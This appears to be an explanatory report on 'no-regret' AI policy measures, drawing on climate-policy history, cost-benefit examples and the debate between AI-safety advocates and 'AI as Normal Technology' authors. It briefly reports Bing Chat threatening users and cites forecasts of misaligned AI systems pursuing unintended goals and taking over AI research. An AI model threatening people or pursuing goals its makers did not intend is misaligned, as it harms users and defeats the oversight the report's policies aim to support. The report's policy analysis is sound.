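# No-regret AI policy: building government capacity that skeptics of AI danger can accept

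## No-regret measures and the people they must persuade

No-regret AI policy consists of government measures on artificial intelligence that are worth their cost whether or not AI systems ever become dangerous on a large scale. The measures usually proposed are official testing of AI models, incident reporting, transparency duties for AI companies, technical hiring and public money for research.

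The case for no-regret measures starts from timing. To respond sensibly to a new technology, a government needs people who understand it, secure places to test it, information from the companies that build it, and legal powers that fit. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on AI governance, that these take years to put in place. They think a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably have missed the period in which a proportionate response was possible. But the people who would have to approve the funding disagree about whether there is any such danger. AI safety advocates think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe and want policy to prepare for it now. Others think the catastrophe is remote or imaginary, and some of them expect the preparations themselves to do harm.

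The disagreement over AI's dangers looks likely to last. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists whose skeptical essay "AI as Normal Technology" the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, expect this because the camps differ in worldview and in what they count as evidence. A measure that is worthwhile on either view would let a legislature act without settling the argument first, and several groups now offer lists of such measures. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes light-touch, cheap steps for the years before any comprehensive law. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* in 2026. They focus on the risk of AI systems taking over AI research, and one of their five criteria is that a measure must cost little,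 or bring clear benefits, even if that risk proves unlikely.

### The terms

A no-regret measure is one whose benefits exceed its costs even if dangerous AI capabilities never arrive. For example, mending leaky water mains prepares a town for drought but also saves water in a wet year. (In machine learning, "no-regret" instead describes an algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.) A low-regret measure loses a little if the danger never arrives and gains much if it does. An example is a developer installing bigger drains than today's rainfall requires. Both examples come from UKCIP's *Identifying Adaptation Options* (2007), a British guide to preparing for climate change.

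The difference between a no-regret measure and insurance matters for persuasion. Suppose, for illustration, that a testing unit costs £10 million a year and saves the government £8 million in bad software purchases. If the danger never arrives, the unit loses £2 million a year, so it is not a no-regret measure. If it would save a further £1 billion in a year when the danger did arrive, it is worth the money to anyone who puts the yearly chance of danger above 0.2 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is zero, or that nobody can estimate it, has no reason to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor are close to that last position. They write that car insurers have a record of past accidents and poker players have an exact model of the game, while forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither. An argument from insurance therefore does not persuade them, though an argument from ordinary benefits can.

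Winter and Bullock concede that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled. They would accept a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted money because of what is at stake in the other 5 per cent, and they would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation. These positions follow from their premise that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution is a real possibility within ten years. For a reader who rejects that premise, spending almost without limit isn't even low-regret.

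Capacity means the staff, information, tools, money and working procedures that let a government act. A fire brigade's crews, hydrant map and emergency line are capacity, but a ban on thatched roofs is not, because it restricts what householders may do. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank in Washington, divides the capacity needed for AI into situational awareness, policy agility and incident response.

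Resilience is a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever its source. A hospital's backup generator is as useful after a storm as after a cyberattack. Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy advice on resilience, and they call most of the measures they list "no regret". They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open models.

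### What climate policy did with the phrase

The phrase "no-regret" has a mixed history in climate policy. In January 1989 James Baker, the new US Secretary of State, told an international panel that the world could not wait for scientific certainty about global warming, and that the first steps should be justified on their own merits. The Los Angeles Times, in *40-Nation Environmental Panel*, gave energy efficiency as the standard example, since it would cut both carbon dioxide and dependence on foreign oil. Bert Bolin, who chaired the panel, agreed that efficiency was critically important but said it would not be enough.

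By the time negotiations on a climate treaty began in 1991, "no regrets" had become one of three principles of American policy, according to *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history by Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency. The principles were that governments should take steps that are useful in their own right, cover all greenhouse gases, and act voluntarily, without binding targets. The Europeans wanted targets but reluctantly gave way. The American administration had used "no regrets" as a reason to begin acting, and it held to the phrase while refusing to go further. Hecht and Tirpak trace the refusal to projected economic costs and Republican views on regulation, so we can't say the no-regrets principle caused it. Still, an AI safety advocate has some reason to worry that a no-regret package could become the most a government will do.

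The strict definition came later, in the 2001 glossary of the IPCC's Working Group III, the UN climate panel's group on cutting emissions. Under that definition, a no-regrets policy brings net social benefits whether or not the climate changes, and the benefits of avoided climate change don't count towards the total. This rule is demanding when applied to AI, because a policy must bring net benefits without counting any catastrophe it averts.

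Practitioners used the term more loosely. UKCIP counted all "building adaptive capacity" as no-regret, including research, monitoring, institutions and even regulation, on the ground that such measures at least pay for themselves. That needs to be shown case by case, since a research programme can waste money. Martin (2023) collected British lists of this kind in *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*. The City of London Corporation classed looking into rainwater harvesting for its own buildings as no-regret, and requiring it in all new developments as low-regret. UKCIP made nearly the same distinction about floods: avoiding a flood plain when choosing a site was no-regret, while restricting development there was low-regret. In both cases, the no-regret measure was a body's decision about its own affairs, and the low-regret measure was a rule that put costs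 on other people. AI policies vary in the same way, from a government hiring its own testers to a government requiring companies to disclose information.

### Five families of measure

Each of the usual measures gives a government something different:

- Government testing of models gives officials their own knowledge of what an AI system can do, so that they need not rely on the developer's account.
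- Incident reporting gives them a record of what has actually gone wrong, and where.
- Transparency duties give them, and usually the public, a view of how companies manage risk inside their own walls.
- Technical hiring gives them people who can read the test results, the reports and the disclosures.
- Research funding gives them methods and independent experts that no single company controls.

This report refers to four institutions throughout. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department of Commerce and tests AI models for the US federal government. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, does the same work for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The National AI Research Resource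 (NAIRR) is a US programme that gives researchers access to shared computing, data and models.

### Three kinds of skeptic

"Skeptic" covers people who doubt different things. A capability skeptic doubts that AI systems will have catastrophic capabilities soon, or at all. Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known current example. They describe a future with AI far more advanced than today's, but they expect its large economic and social effects to arrive as slowly as those of electricity, which factories took decades to use well. Their reasons are that organisations change slowly and that dangerous uses require proof of reliability first. They think people can keep control without drastic intervention. Because they separate progress in methods from adoption, a jump in benchmark scores doesn't by itself refute them. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty, and want policymakers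 to be ready to change course.

A regulation skeptic doubts that government can regulate AI well or legitimately, whatever AI turns out to be able to do. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation". Winter and Bullock (2026), who disagree with him but summarise him fairly, write that he would have government enforce existing law, help industry with soft tools such as voluntary standards, and do little else. Skeptics often cite nuclear power, where heavy regulation arguably deprived the world of a great deal of cheap, clean energy that would have prevented many deaths from air pollution.

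Winter and Bullock reply that this position usually rests on an unstated doubt about AI's capabilities. Hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons, so anyone who expected AI to have comparable military importance would accept some oversight. This reply works against a flat refusal of all regulation, but less well against someone who thinks officials are bad at this sort of task, because an incompetent regulator does more damage as the technology grows more important. Winter and Bullock themselves fear that an unprepared government would harm industry without helping the public. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is nearer the middle. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits from developers of large models. He then praised a lighter successor, SB 53, as more balanced and technically realistic, according to Tran's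 *The Age of AI Anxiety* (2025).

Critics of the third kind hold that present harms matter more than speculative ones. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, call them "ethicists", for want of a better word, and describe them as concerned with the treatment of data workers or the use of AI for surveillance. Some of these critics regard talk of extinction as a trick companies use to distract from their existing products. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who also belong in this group, list discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance among the likely results of ordinary AI, and write that on their view such risks become "far more important than the catastrophic ones".

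The two positions are different, even though the same two people appear twice. Someone can believe in long-run catastrophe and still put the wrongly rejected job applicant first. It is also possible to dismiss both concerns, as in a venture capitalist's manifesto, cited by Arnold and Toner, that lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under "The Enemy".

### What each would have to accept

Take a single measure, a legal duty to report AI incidents, and put it to each of them.

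To persuade the capability skeptic, the reports must be useful even if AI never does anything worse than it does now, and they might well be. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's own tests but, in hospitals, missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. A good reporting scheme would pick up such failures, and they include adverse-event reporting among the policies they expect to help however AI develops.

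Regulation skeptics will ask who receives the reports, what powers come with them and whether those powers will grow, largely regardless of how likely catastrophe is. These concerns underlie the foothold objection, that a harmless-looking capacity measure makes later, heavier control more likely. Advocates sometimes add to the suspicion unintentionally. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* bases its case for crisis preparedness on ordinary threats such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, then adds that the work would also help to spot early signs of more extreme ones. AI safety advocates will see that as an added benefit, but it will make regulation skeptics examine the details more closely. It is easier to win support for hiring from the political right. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the conservative America First Policy Institute,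 asks Congress for faster recruitment of AI experts and presents this as a way for government to catch up with industry.

Critics concerned with present harms will ask whether the scheme counts those harms. A duty to report only catastrophic risks would offer them almost nothing. Arnold and Toner propose a public system of incident tracking, with government money and investigatory powers, which they think could satisfy both ethicists and people who fear catastrophe. But skeptics of regulation are likely to resist the investigatory powers, so a change that wins over one group can lose another. Any claim that a measure is acceptable to skeptics therefore has to specify which skeptics and which version of the measure.

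The value of a no-regret package depends on whether its measures shorten response time and whether skeptics accept them. Response time is the interval between an event (a harm, a breach or a new capability) and an effective official action. Acceptance has to show in votes and budgets as well as in essays. A measure can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, skeptics might accept a voluntary reporting form that no company fills in, even though it does not shorten response time.

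## How to test whether a measure is no-regret

Testing whether a measure is no-regret takes four steps: listing all its costs, counting only the benefits that would remain if dangerous AI capabilities never arrived, comparing the two, and accounting for the chance that the measure leads to something costlier. The last step matters most to regulation skeptics, but climate economists mostly skipped it and worked on the first three. The IPCC noted in 2001 that a broader definition of no-regret could require a policy not to shut out better outcomes later, for example through lock-in, but that researchers had not taken up the idea.

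### The costs

Compliance costs are easier to understate than public spending, which appears in a budget. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and security measures to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce. Winter and Bullock put the total burden at about five companies each sending one email every few months, but someone has to write, check and approve what goes into the email. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't object to the basic idea, though they suggested changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed that the government would have to keep the information secure.

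A new duty also takes officials away from other work. If an agency has six engineers who can test a model and moves two of them to a reporting database, it will test fewer models. Estimates of a policy's cost tend to leave out losses like this. The IPCC (2007) found that studies of no-regret climate options usually did not count all the side effects on other people or all the costs of carrying out a policy.

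Lock-in means being stuck with a rule after circumstances change. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that this threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind R1, its leading reasoning model of January 2025. Changing the threshold would have taken a new bill. An agency can revise a definition faster, but only if the legislature gives it more power, and regulation skeptics will count that as a drawback too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a less obvious kind of lock-in. If a law divides decisions only into those that are fully automated and those that are not, companies have less reason to try intermediate forms of human oversight.

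### The benefits that remain

As in the climate definition, an averted catastrophe doesn't count as a benefit. Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, recommends a similar exercise, in which policymakers who count on AI performance improving steadily could ask what a policy would lose if performance flattened.

If AI turns out to be harmless, a government testing unit might still help the government buy better software, warn early of unreliable products and give other agencies sound advice. Its tests might also show that a model cannot do something people feared, which may spare companies an unnecessary rule. This last benefit arises only if the feared harm isn't real, so it counts toward the unit's value in that case.

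The test needs a definition of the harmless future. Winter and Bullock cite reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. If "dangerous capabilities never arrive" means that AI becomes no more dangerous than it already is, defending hospitals against that sort of hacking counts as an ordinary benefit. If it means that AI could never do such things, that benefit doesn't count. The first meaning is more sensible, since governments have to deal with the models that exist. But anyone applying the test should say which meaning they are using, because it may decide the result.

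It also matters what would have happened without the measure. The IPCC explained that studies assuming an efficient economy could never find a no-regret option, since in such an economy every cut in emissions had to cost something. A free gain is possible only where a market or an institution is failing, so an advocate should be able to name the failure. California's SB 53 shows why the comparison with no measure matters. According to Winter and Bullock, the law essentially obliges companies to publish safety documents like the ones they were already publishing voluntarily. This keeps the compliance cost low, but it also means the law adds little new information unless a company would otherwise have stopped publishing. An advocate who calls the cost negligible because companies already do the work can't also count all of the information as a benefit.

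European Union law has a similar but weaker test. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure is balanced if its burden "does not clearly outweigh its benefit" (*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, 2026), and regulators have some discretion in judging this. A measure could therefore pass even if its burden slightly exceeds its benefit. It could also pass because it might prevent catastrophes, a benefit that a no-regret calculation leaves out.

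### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. A government sets up an incident-reporting scheme with a total cost of c = 1. In a future where AI stays harmless, the scheme brings benefits of b = 1.2, so after three steps it is ahead by 0.2.

Now suppose the scheme could lead to a licensing regime for AI developers. In the harmless future nobody needs that regime, and it costs society L = 50 in lost products, lost competition and paperwork. Let p be the probability that the scheme brings the regime about. The expected net cost is then

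c − b + pL

and the scheme stops being no-regret when this rises above zero. That happens when p is greater than (b − c)/L, which is 0.2/50, or 0.4 per cent. One chance in 250 is enough to cancel the gain.

The threshold moves a great deal when the other numbers change:

| Ordinary benefit (b), with c = 1 | L = 10 | L = 50 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | fails even if p = 0 | fails even if p = 0 | fails even if p = 0 |
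| 1.1 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 1.2 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 2.0 | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |

The no-regret label can easily be wrong because it depends on a small difference between two rough estimates. If b is 1.1 instead of 1.2, an error of about 8 per cent, the tolerable risk of licensing halves. Nobody can forecast the benefits of a reporting scheme that accurately. Doubling b from 1.2 to 2.4 raises the tolerable risk sevenfold, from 0.4 to 2.8 per cent, while halving L only doubles it. A designer with a thin margin therefore gains most by making the scheme more useful for ordinary purposes.

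The probability p is the extra chance of an unneeded licensing regime that the scheme causes. If that chance is 3 per cent without the scheme and 3.3 per cent with it, p is 0.3 per cent. It excludes any licensing that a government adopts because AI has become dangerous, since that doesn't happen in the harmless future. It could be negative if Winter and Bullock are right that unprepared governments are more likely to regulate harshly. People disagree about how large p is in practice, but they don't have to settle on a figure. Someone who thinks it is 0.02 per cent and someone who thinks it is 0.2 per cent can both support the scheme in the example.

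The combined risk of several measures can be greater than the sum of their separate risks. Ten schemes like this one would be ahead by 2 in total, so the package would still break even with a 4 per cent chance of leading to licensing. But a register of models, a team of testers and a duty to undergo audits might each add almost nothing to that chance, yet together supply most of what a licensing office would need. Anyone assembling a package therefore has to do the calculation for the whole package as well as for each measure.

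### Robustness or insurance

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of the same measures as Winter and Bullock, but they give a different justification, which can persuade different people.

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has good grounds for a probability of AI catastrophe, and they also object to the rest of the cost-benefit calculation. They think a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size. For example, limiting who can build powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe, but they argue that it might also make one more likely. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they don't see how to put a number on breaking that principle. They would therefore refuse to give L a value in the worked example.

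They ask instead for robust policies, which "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They add that policies should be acceptable to people with a wide range of values. They think a compromise between the camps won't achieve this, because some measures that reduce the risks that concern one camp increase the risks that concern the other.

Robustness is looser than the no-regret test in one way, because a reporting form that costs almost nothing and achieves nothing is "not harmful" but isn't no-regret. Robustness is also broader, because it covers everyone's assumptions, including that AI will stay ordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging open model releases, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend pursuing these cautiously, so they evidently treat robustness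 as a strong preference rather than a strict requirement.

A test of robustness probably can't avoid probabilities altogether. Almost any measure could conceivably lead to a bad outcome. For example, a hiring programme could train the future staff of a censorship office. Anyone who dismisses that possibility has judged it improbable. There is more evidence for this kind of judgement than for a forecast of AI catastrophe, because we can check whether the powers of many past agencies grew. A skeptic who rejects estimates of AI doom can therefore still have a view on how likely a measure is to lead to a bad outcome.

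Winter and Bullock start instead from the possibility of what they call transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They also assume that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it, and that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight. They oppose strict rules now because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Under their strategy, which they call "radical optionality", governments would hold off on restrictions while they hire, test and collect information, so that they can respond to what actually happens. They argue that this would cost companies almost nothing and hardly slow innovation,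 and that taxpayers would pay little compared with what is at stake.

Whether a measure's cost is small enough depends on what the money achieves. A measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted breaks even if it is worth twenty times its cost in the other 5 per cent of cases. Winter and Bullock go much further and claim that the costs would be justified "a thousand times over in expectation". With a 5 per cent chance of being useful, a testing unit that costs £10 million would then have to be worth 20,000 times its cost, or £200 billion, in the cases where it was needed. Getting through a second industrial revolution safely would be worth more than that, but the unit should be credited only with the difference it would make, which they do not estimate.

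The unit would also have to be ready in time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that are valuable in many scenarios, but warns that on the shortest credible timelines many preparations may not be ready soon enough. If the unit has an even chance of being ready, the break-even value in the example rises from twenty to forty times the cost.

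The case for radical optionality concedes that its policies would "mostly be redundant" without the danger, which makes them insurance rather than no-regret measures. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, says he won't try to persuade readers who are certain that advanced AI is hype. He asks the rest to grant only "some possibility" of transformative AI in the next 15 years or so. A capability skeptic who grants that still can't tell how much insurance to buy.

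Insurance can be a good reason to adopt a measure. The IPCC defended early cuts in emissions by comparing them to fire insurance, which is sensible even though most houses never burn down. It thought failing to act was a larger risk than acting unnecessarily. It also described building capacity to reduce emissions as consistent with the insurance approach, whereas UKCIP had classed building capacity to adapt to climate change as no-regret.

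Part of an AI measure can be no-regret even if the rest is not. Winter and Bullock want governments to recruit more top experts than today's rules require, to create a reserve for emergencies. The experts a government needs for its present work may well pay for themselves, but the reserve probably won't unless an emergency comes. For example, hiring the first ten testers might be no-regret, while hiring another forty might be insurance against an emergency. An advocate would do well to request the two groups in separate budget lines, so that a capability skeptic can vote for the first ten without having to believe the emergency will come.

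### How much evidence should come first

Many skeptics make the simpler demand that governments have evidence of harm before they regulate. Hardly anyone opposes using evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how two US administrations with sharply different views of regulation both directed agencies to base policy on it. People disagree about what a government should do while the evidence is missing.

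Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, including Narayanan, set out the evidence-first position in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used similar language about evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. An obvious strength of the position is that it guards against adopting a rule that is expensive, hard to undo, and useless if the danger is imaginary. In the worked example, it means refusing to incur L on a guess.

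The main reply, made in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), is that waiting doesn't produce the evidence, because the companies that hold much of it have reasons to keep it to themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on the technical and management decisions that led to them. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put known dangers in writing, since the documents can turn up in court.

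Existing evidence can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings. Casper and colleagues add that industries facing regulation have often called for more research to delay it. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

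They also object that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had undisclosed industry positions, including a vice-presidency at Meta and the co-founding of several AI companies. A note was later added to the article saying that some affiliations were unlisted, but it didn't name them. Leaving them out was poor practice, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

More useful is their distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. For process rules they say the opposite holds, since these are how a government finds things out. They list 15 such measures, including a national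 AI institute, registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. In February 2025, by their count, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place. The UK and the US had one each, their AI institutes. (California and New York have since passed transparency laws.)

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. The 2024 article applied its high standard only to highly committal policy. Like its critics, it called for registration, testing and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. By 2025 Bommasani's group more definitely wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to tell the public more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. It acknowledged that tobacco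 and fossil fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty, and it listed several of its members' business interests.

There is also some common ground on what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts prediction, modelling and historical experience as evidence, alongside observed harm. On that view, the absence of a disaster so far doesn't settle the matter. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they don't know and revise their controls as they learn more. It rejects both waiting for definitive proof and imposing broad restrictions based on speculation alone.

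A process rule still isn't necessarily no-regret. Casper and colleagues say that the worst result of registration would be some unintended paperwork, and that this is negligible beside the long list of large-scale risks from AI. A capability skeptic would remove the catastrophic risks from that list before comparing. The paperwork might still be worthwhile, because the remaining risks include harms that are already happening, but showing this requires weighing the paperwork against those remaining risks alone.

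The measures can also impose burdens other than paperwork. One of the 15 would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. It is meant to make companies more careful by exposing them to lawsuits, which they will reasonably see as a burden. A duty to report incidents to a regulator is a much lighter one. Both measures count as "process", so using that label doesn't replace listing the burdens of each.

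Casper and colleagues also answer the worry that process rules will grow into substantive ones. They grant that this can happen, but say it would be because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. This is a good answer when the information shows a real danger, since a rule that society turns out to need is not part of L. It is weaker when officials misread an ambiguous test result or a single alarming incident report causes a panic.

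Deciding in advance what evidence would justify which response can reduce that risk. Winter and Bullock favour such conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, and Bommasani's group made a similar suggestion in 2025. People who disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Conditional rules can end a measure as well as expand it. For example, a reporting law might require testing after a certain kind of confirmed incident, but close the reporting scheme after three years if officials have learned nothing new from its reports.

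## What "AI as normal technology" authors recommend and where AI safety advocates agree

Narayanan and Kapoor give their policy advice in the last part of their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. People who expect AI to transform the world within ten years make many of the same recommendations, and in November 2025 some of them wrote a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor about what they all agreed on. The joint essay is good evidence that capability skeptics and AI safety advocates can support the same measures. But the wording needs close reading, because two people can both ask for "transparency" and have different laws in mind.

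### Why they expect compromise to fail

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a compromise giving each camp in the AI debate half of what it wants is unlikely to work. People who fear a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, have reason to keep powerful AI in few hands under central control. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what people will do with AI, from terrorism to ordinary business practices that widen inequality. They want to prevent power from concentrating, which often means making powerful AI more widely available. If a legislature compromised by licensing only the five largest developers, it would entrench those five, and a sixth company could still build a superintelligence.

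Some measures help whichever view of AI's future is right. Narayanan and Kapoor call improving transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk. If a company publishes how it tests its models, the information is useful both to someone looking for early signs of superintelligence and to someone looking for a biased hiring tool, and neither has to give anything up. Companies may object, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard the balance between industry and outsiders as mostly separate from the dispute about AI's future. Transparency is therefore "unconditionally" helpful in the sense that it helps however AI develops, though the costs of a badly written disclosure requirement could still exceed its benefits.

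"AI as Normal Technology" also recommends that governments treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right and consider what evidence each AI policy will produce or destroy. Open models, for example, let outside researchers study risks, while closed ones may make it easier to monitor how people use them. The paper describes compromise as healthy only in research funding, presumably because a budget, unlike a licence, can be divided.

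### Four groups of resilience policy

Their overall strategy is resilience. They start from a scheme by Marchant and Stevens, which lists four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution operate before harm occurs, and liability and resilience operate after it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly, because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. Liability is better, but it is often unclear who or what caused a harm. Resilience in their sense includes preparation, since it means acting now to limit damage later. They sort the proposals into four groups:

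| Group | Their examples | "No regret"? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of society | Democracy, a free press, equitable labour markets | Yes |
| Preparing for technical defence and policymaking | Research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, AI literacy, international cooperation | Yes |
| Measures that help whatever AI becomes | Early warning systems, defences against known risks, adverse event reporting, protection for whistleblowers and researchers | Yes |
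| Measures that help if AI stays normal | Competition, open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators instead of one | No |

"AI as Normal Technology" calls a policy "no regret" if it will help regardless of the future of AI, without weighing that help against the policy's downsides. That omission matters most for the first group. A subsidy for newspapers might do some good in every possible future and still waste money, and a regulation skeptic might count government funding of the press as a harm in itself. The second and third groups are closer to the usual no-regret package and explicitly include incident reporting, transparency duties, technical hiring and research funding. Government testing of models isn't on the list, although an early warning system would probably need it.

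### The fourth group

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer open models partly because they think nonproliferation can't last. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. All three make restrictions harder to enforce, so governments would have to make them harsher.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that restrictions create single points of failure. If most software depends on a few models, a flaw in one of them exposes everything built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relied on keeping a model secret would also have few other defences if someone stole it. The paper recommends putting defences closer to where harm happens. For instance, would-be bioterrorists need materials and equipment as well as information, and controls on materials and equipment work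 whether the information came from a chatbot or a library.

AI safety advocates object most to this group. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting organisation best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly surpass people. In 2025 it published a long critique, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project's members expect AI to begin improving itself in a continuing loop within two to ten years, which would make spreading AI widely among defenders poor protection. If the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers didn't intend, adding more defenders doesn't help.

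The critics also question Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that distributing AI widely makes government more adaptable. They ask whether it would be easier to tighten financial sanctions after a terrorist attack in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a good objection because it doesn't depend on superintelligence. A widely distributed system may survive a shock better than a concentrated one, but officials have a harder time changing it quickly. A government that wants to respond fast has some reason to prefer having only a few developers to contact.

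The two camps disagree less about open models than the April essay suggests. The AI Futures Project calls it a strawman that safety groups want to ban open models while leaving corporate AI alone. Its members expect the leading companies to reach a dangerous level well before open developers do, and they are happy to focus on the companies. They add that most attempts at safety regulation have included exemptions for open-source projects. The two camps still disagree more about what to do about the most advanced companies.

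The critique also argues for early preparation. It says this generation can take some basic steps on AI even if the crisis is 50 or 100 years away, just as past generations should have built nuclear power stations, restrained public debt and used antibiotics more sparingly. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor to people who thought in early March 2020 that a coronavirus pandemic was too speculative to prepare for. These are arguments for insurance, but they can't show that a measure is no-regret.

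They describe Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". They say that many of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations mirror their own, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that the critique "mostly talks past us". The AI Futures Project treats self-improving AI as the central question. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie in organisations, laws and the slow work of putting a technology to use, which an AI system can't remove by improving its own design. They admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. They also think the parts of each worldview depend on each other so closely that a mixture of the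 two would probably be incoherent, and that if their own view is wrong, it will be entirely wrong.

For these reasons they declined to answer point by point. This is a fair response to an argument about superintelligence, but it leaves the question about the banks unanswered. More practically, they wrote that common ground on policy matters more than common ground on beliefs. They said that even the easy measures will be very hard to enact, and that if the two camps can't enact those, there is little hope for the radical ones.

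### The joint essay

In July 2025 the Georgetown policy centre CSET hosted a two-day workshop whose participants looked for near-term questions on which the camps strongly disagreed. They included Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini drafted an article based on conversations there and elsewhere, and Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen and two more *AI 2027* authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, rewrote it until it represented all their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

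They could agree because they considered the periods before and after "strong AGI" separately. Strong AGI means AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. Until then, all of them expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology. They also agree that if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all. When they wrote, the three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, so even they expected AI to remain broadly normal for several more years.

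They agree on five matters that bear on a no-regret package:

- **Transparency.** The law should require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures. Developers should also publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe.
- **Auditing.** Independent auditors should evaluate systems regularly during training and again at the end of it.
- **Whistleblowers.** Employees who report problems need stronger protection, and independent researchers need a legal safe harbour.
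- **Government expertise.** Governments need technical staff who can follow what AI can do and how people are using it. They can also test models, especially where national security is involved, and coordinate defences that AI companies can't install themselves.
- **Secret acceleration.** Rapid improvement in AI capabilities behind closed doors would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Information about capabilities, safety methods and incidents should therefore reach the public quickly.

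The clause on auditing is a concession by Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that risks come mainly from deploying AI but here support inspecting systems that nobody has deployed. The agreement on secret acceleration is also notable, because the camps disagree about whether an explosive improvement is likely. *AI 2027* predicts one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to hold it back, but they agree that outsiders should know if they are wrong.

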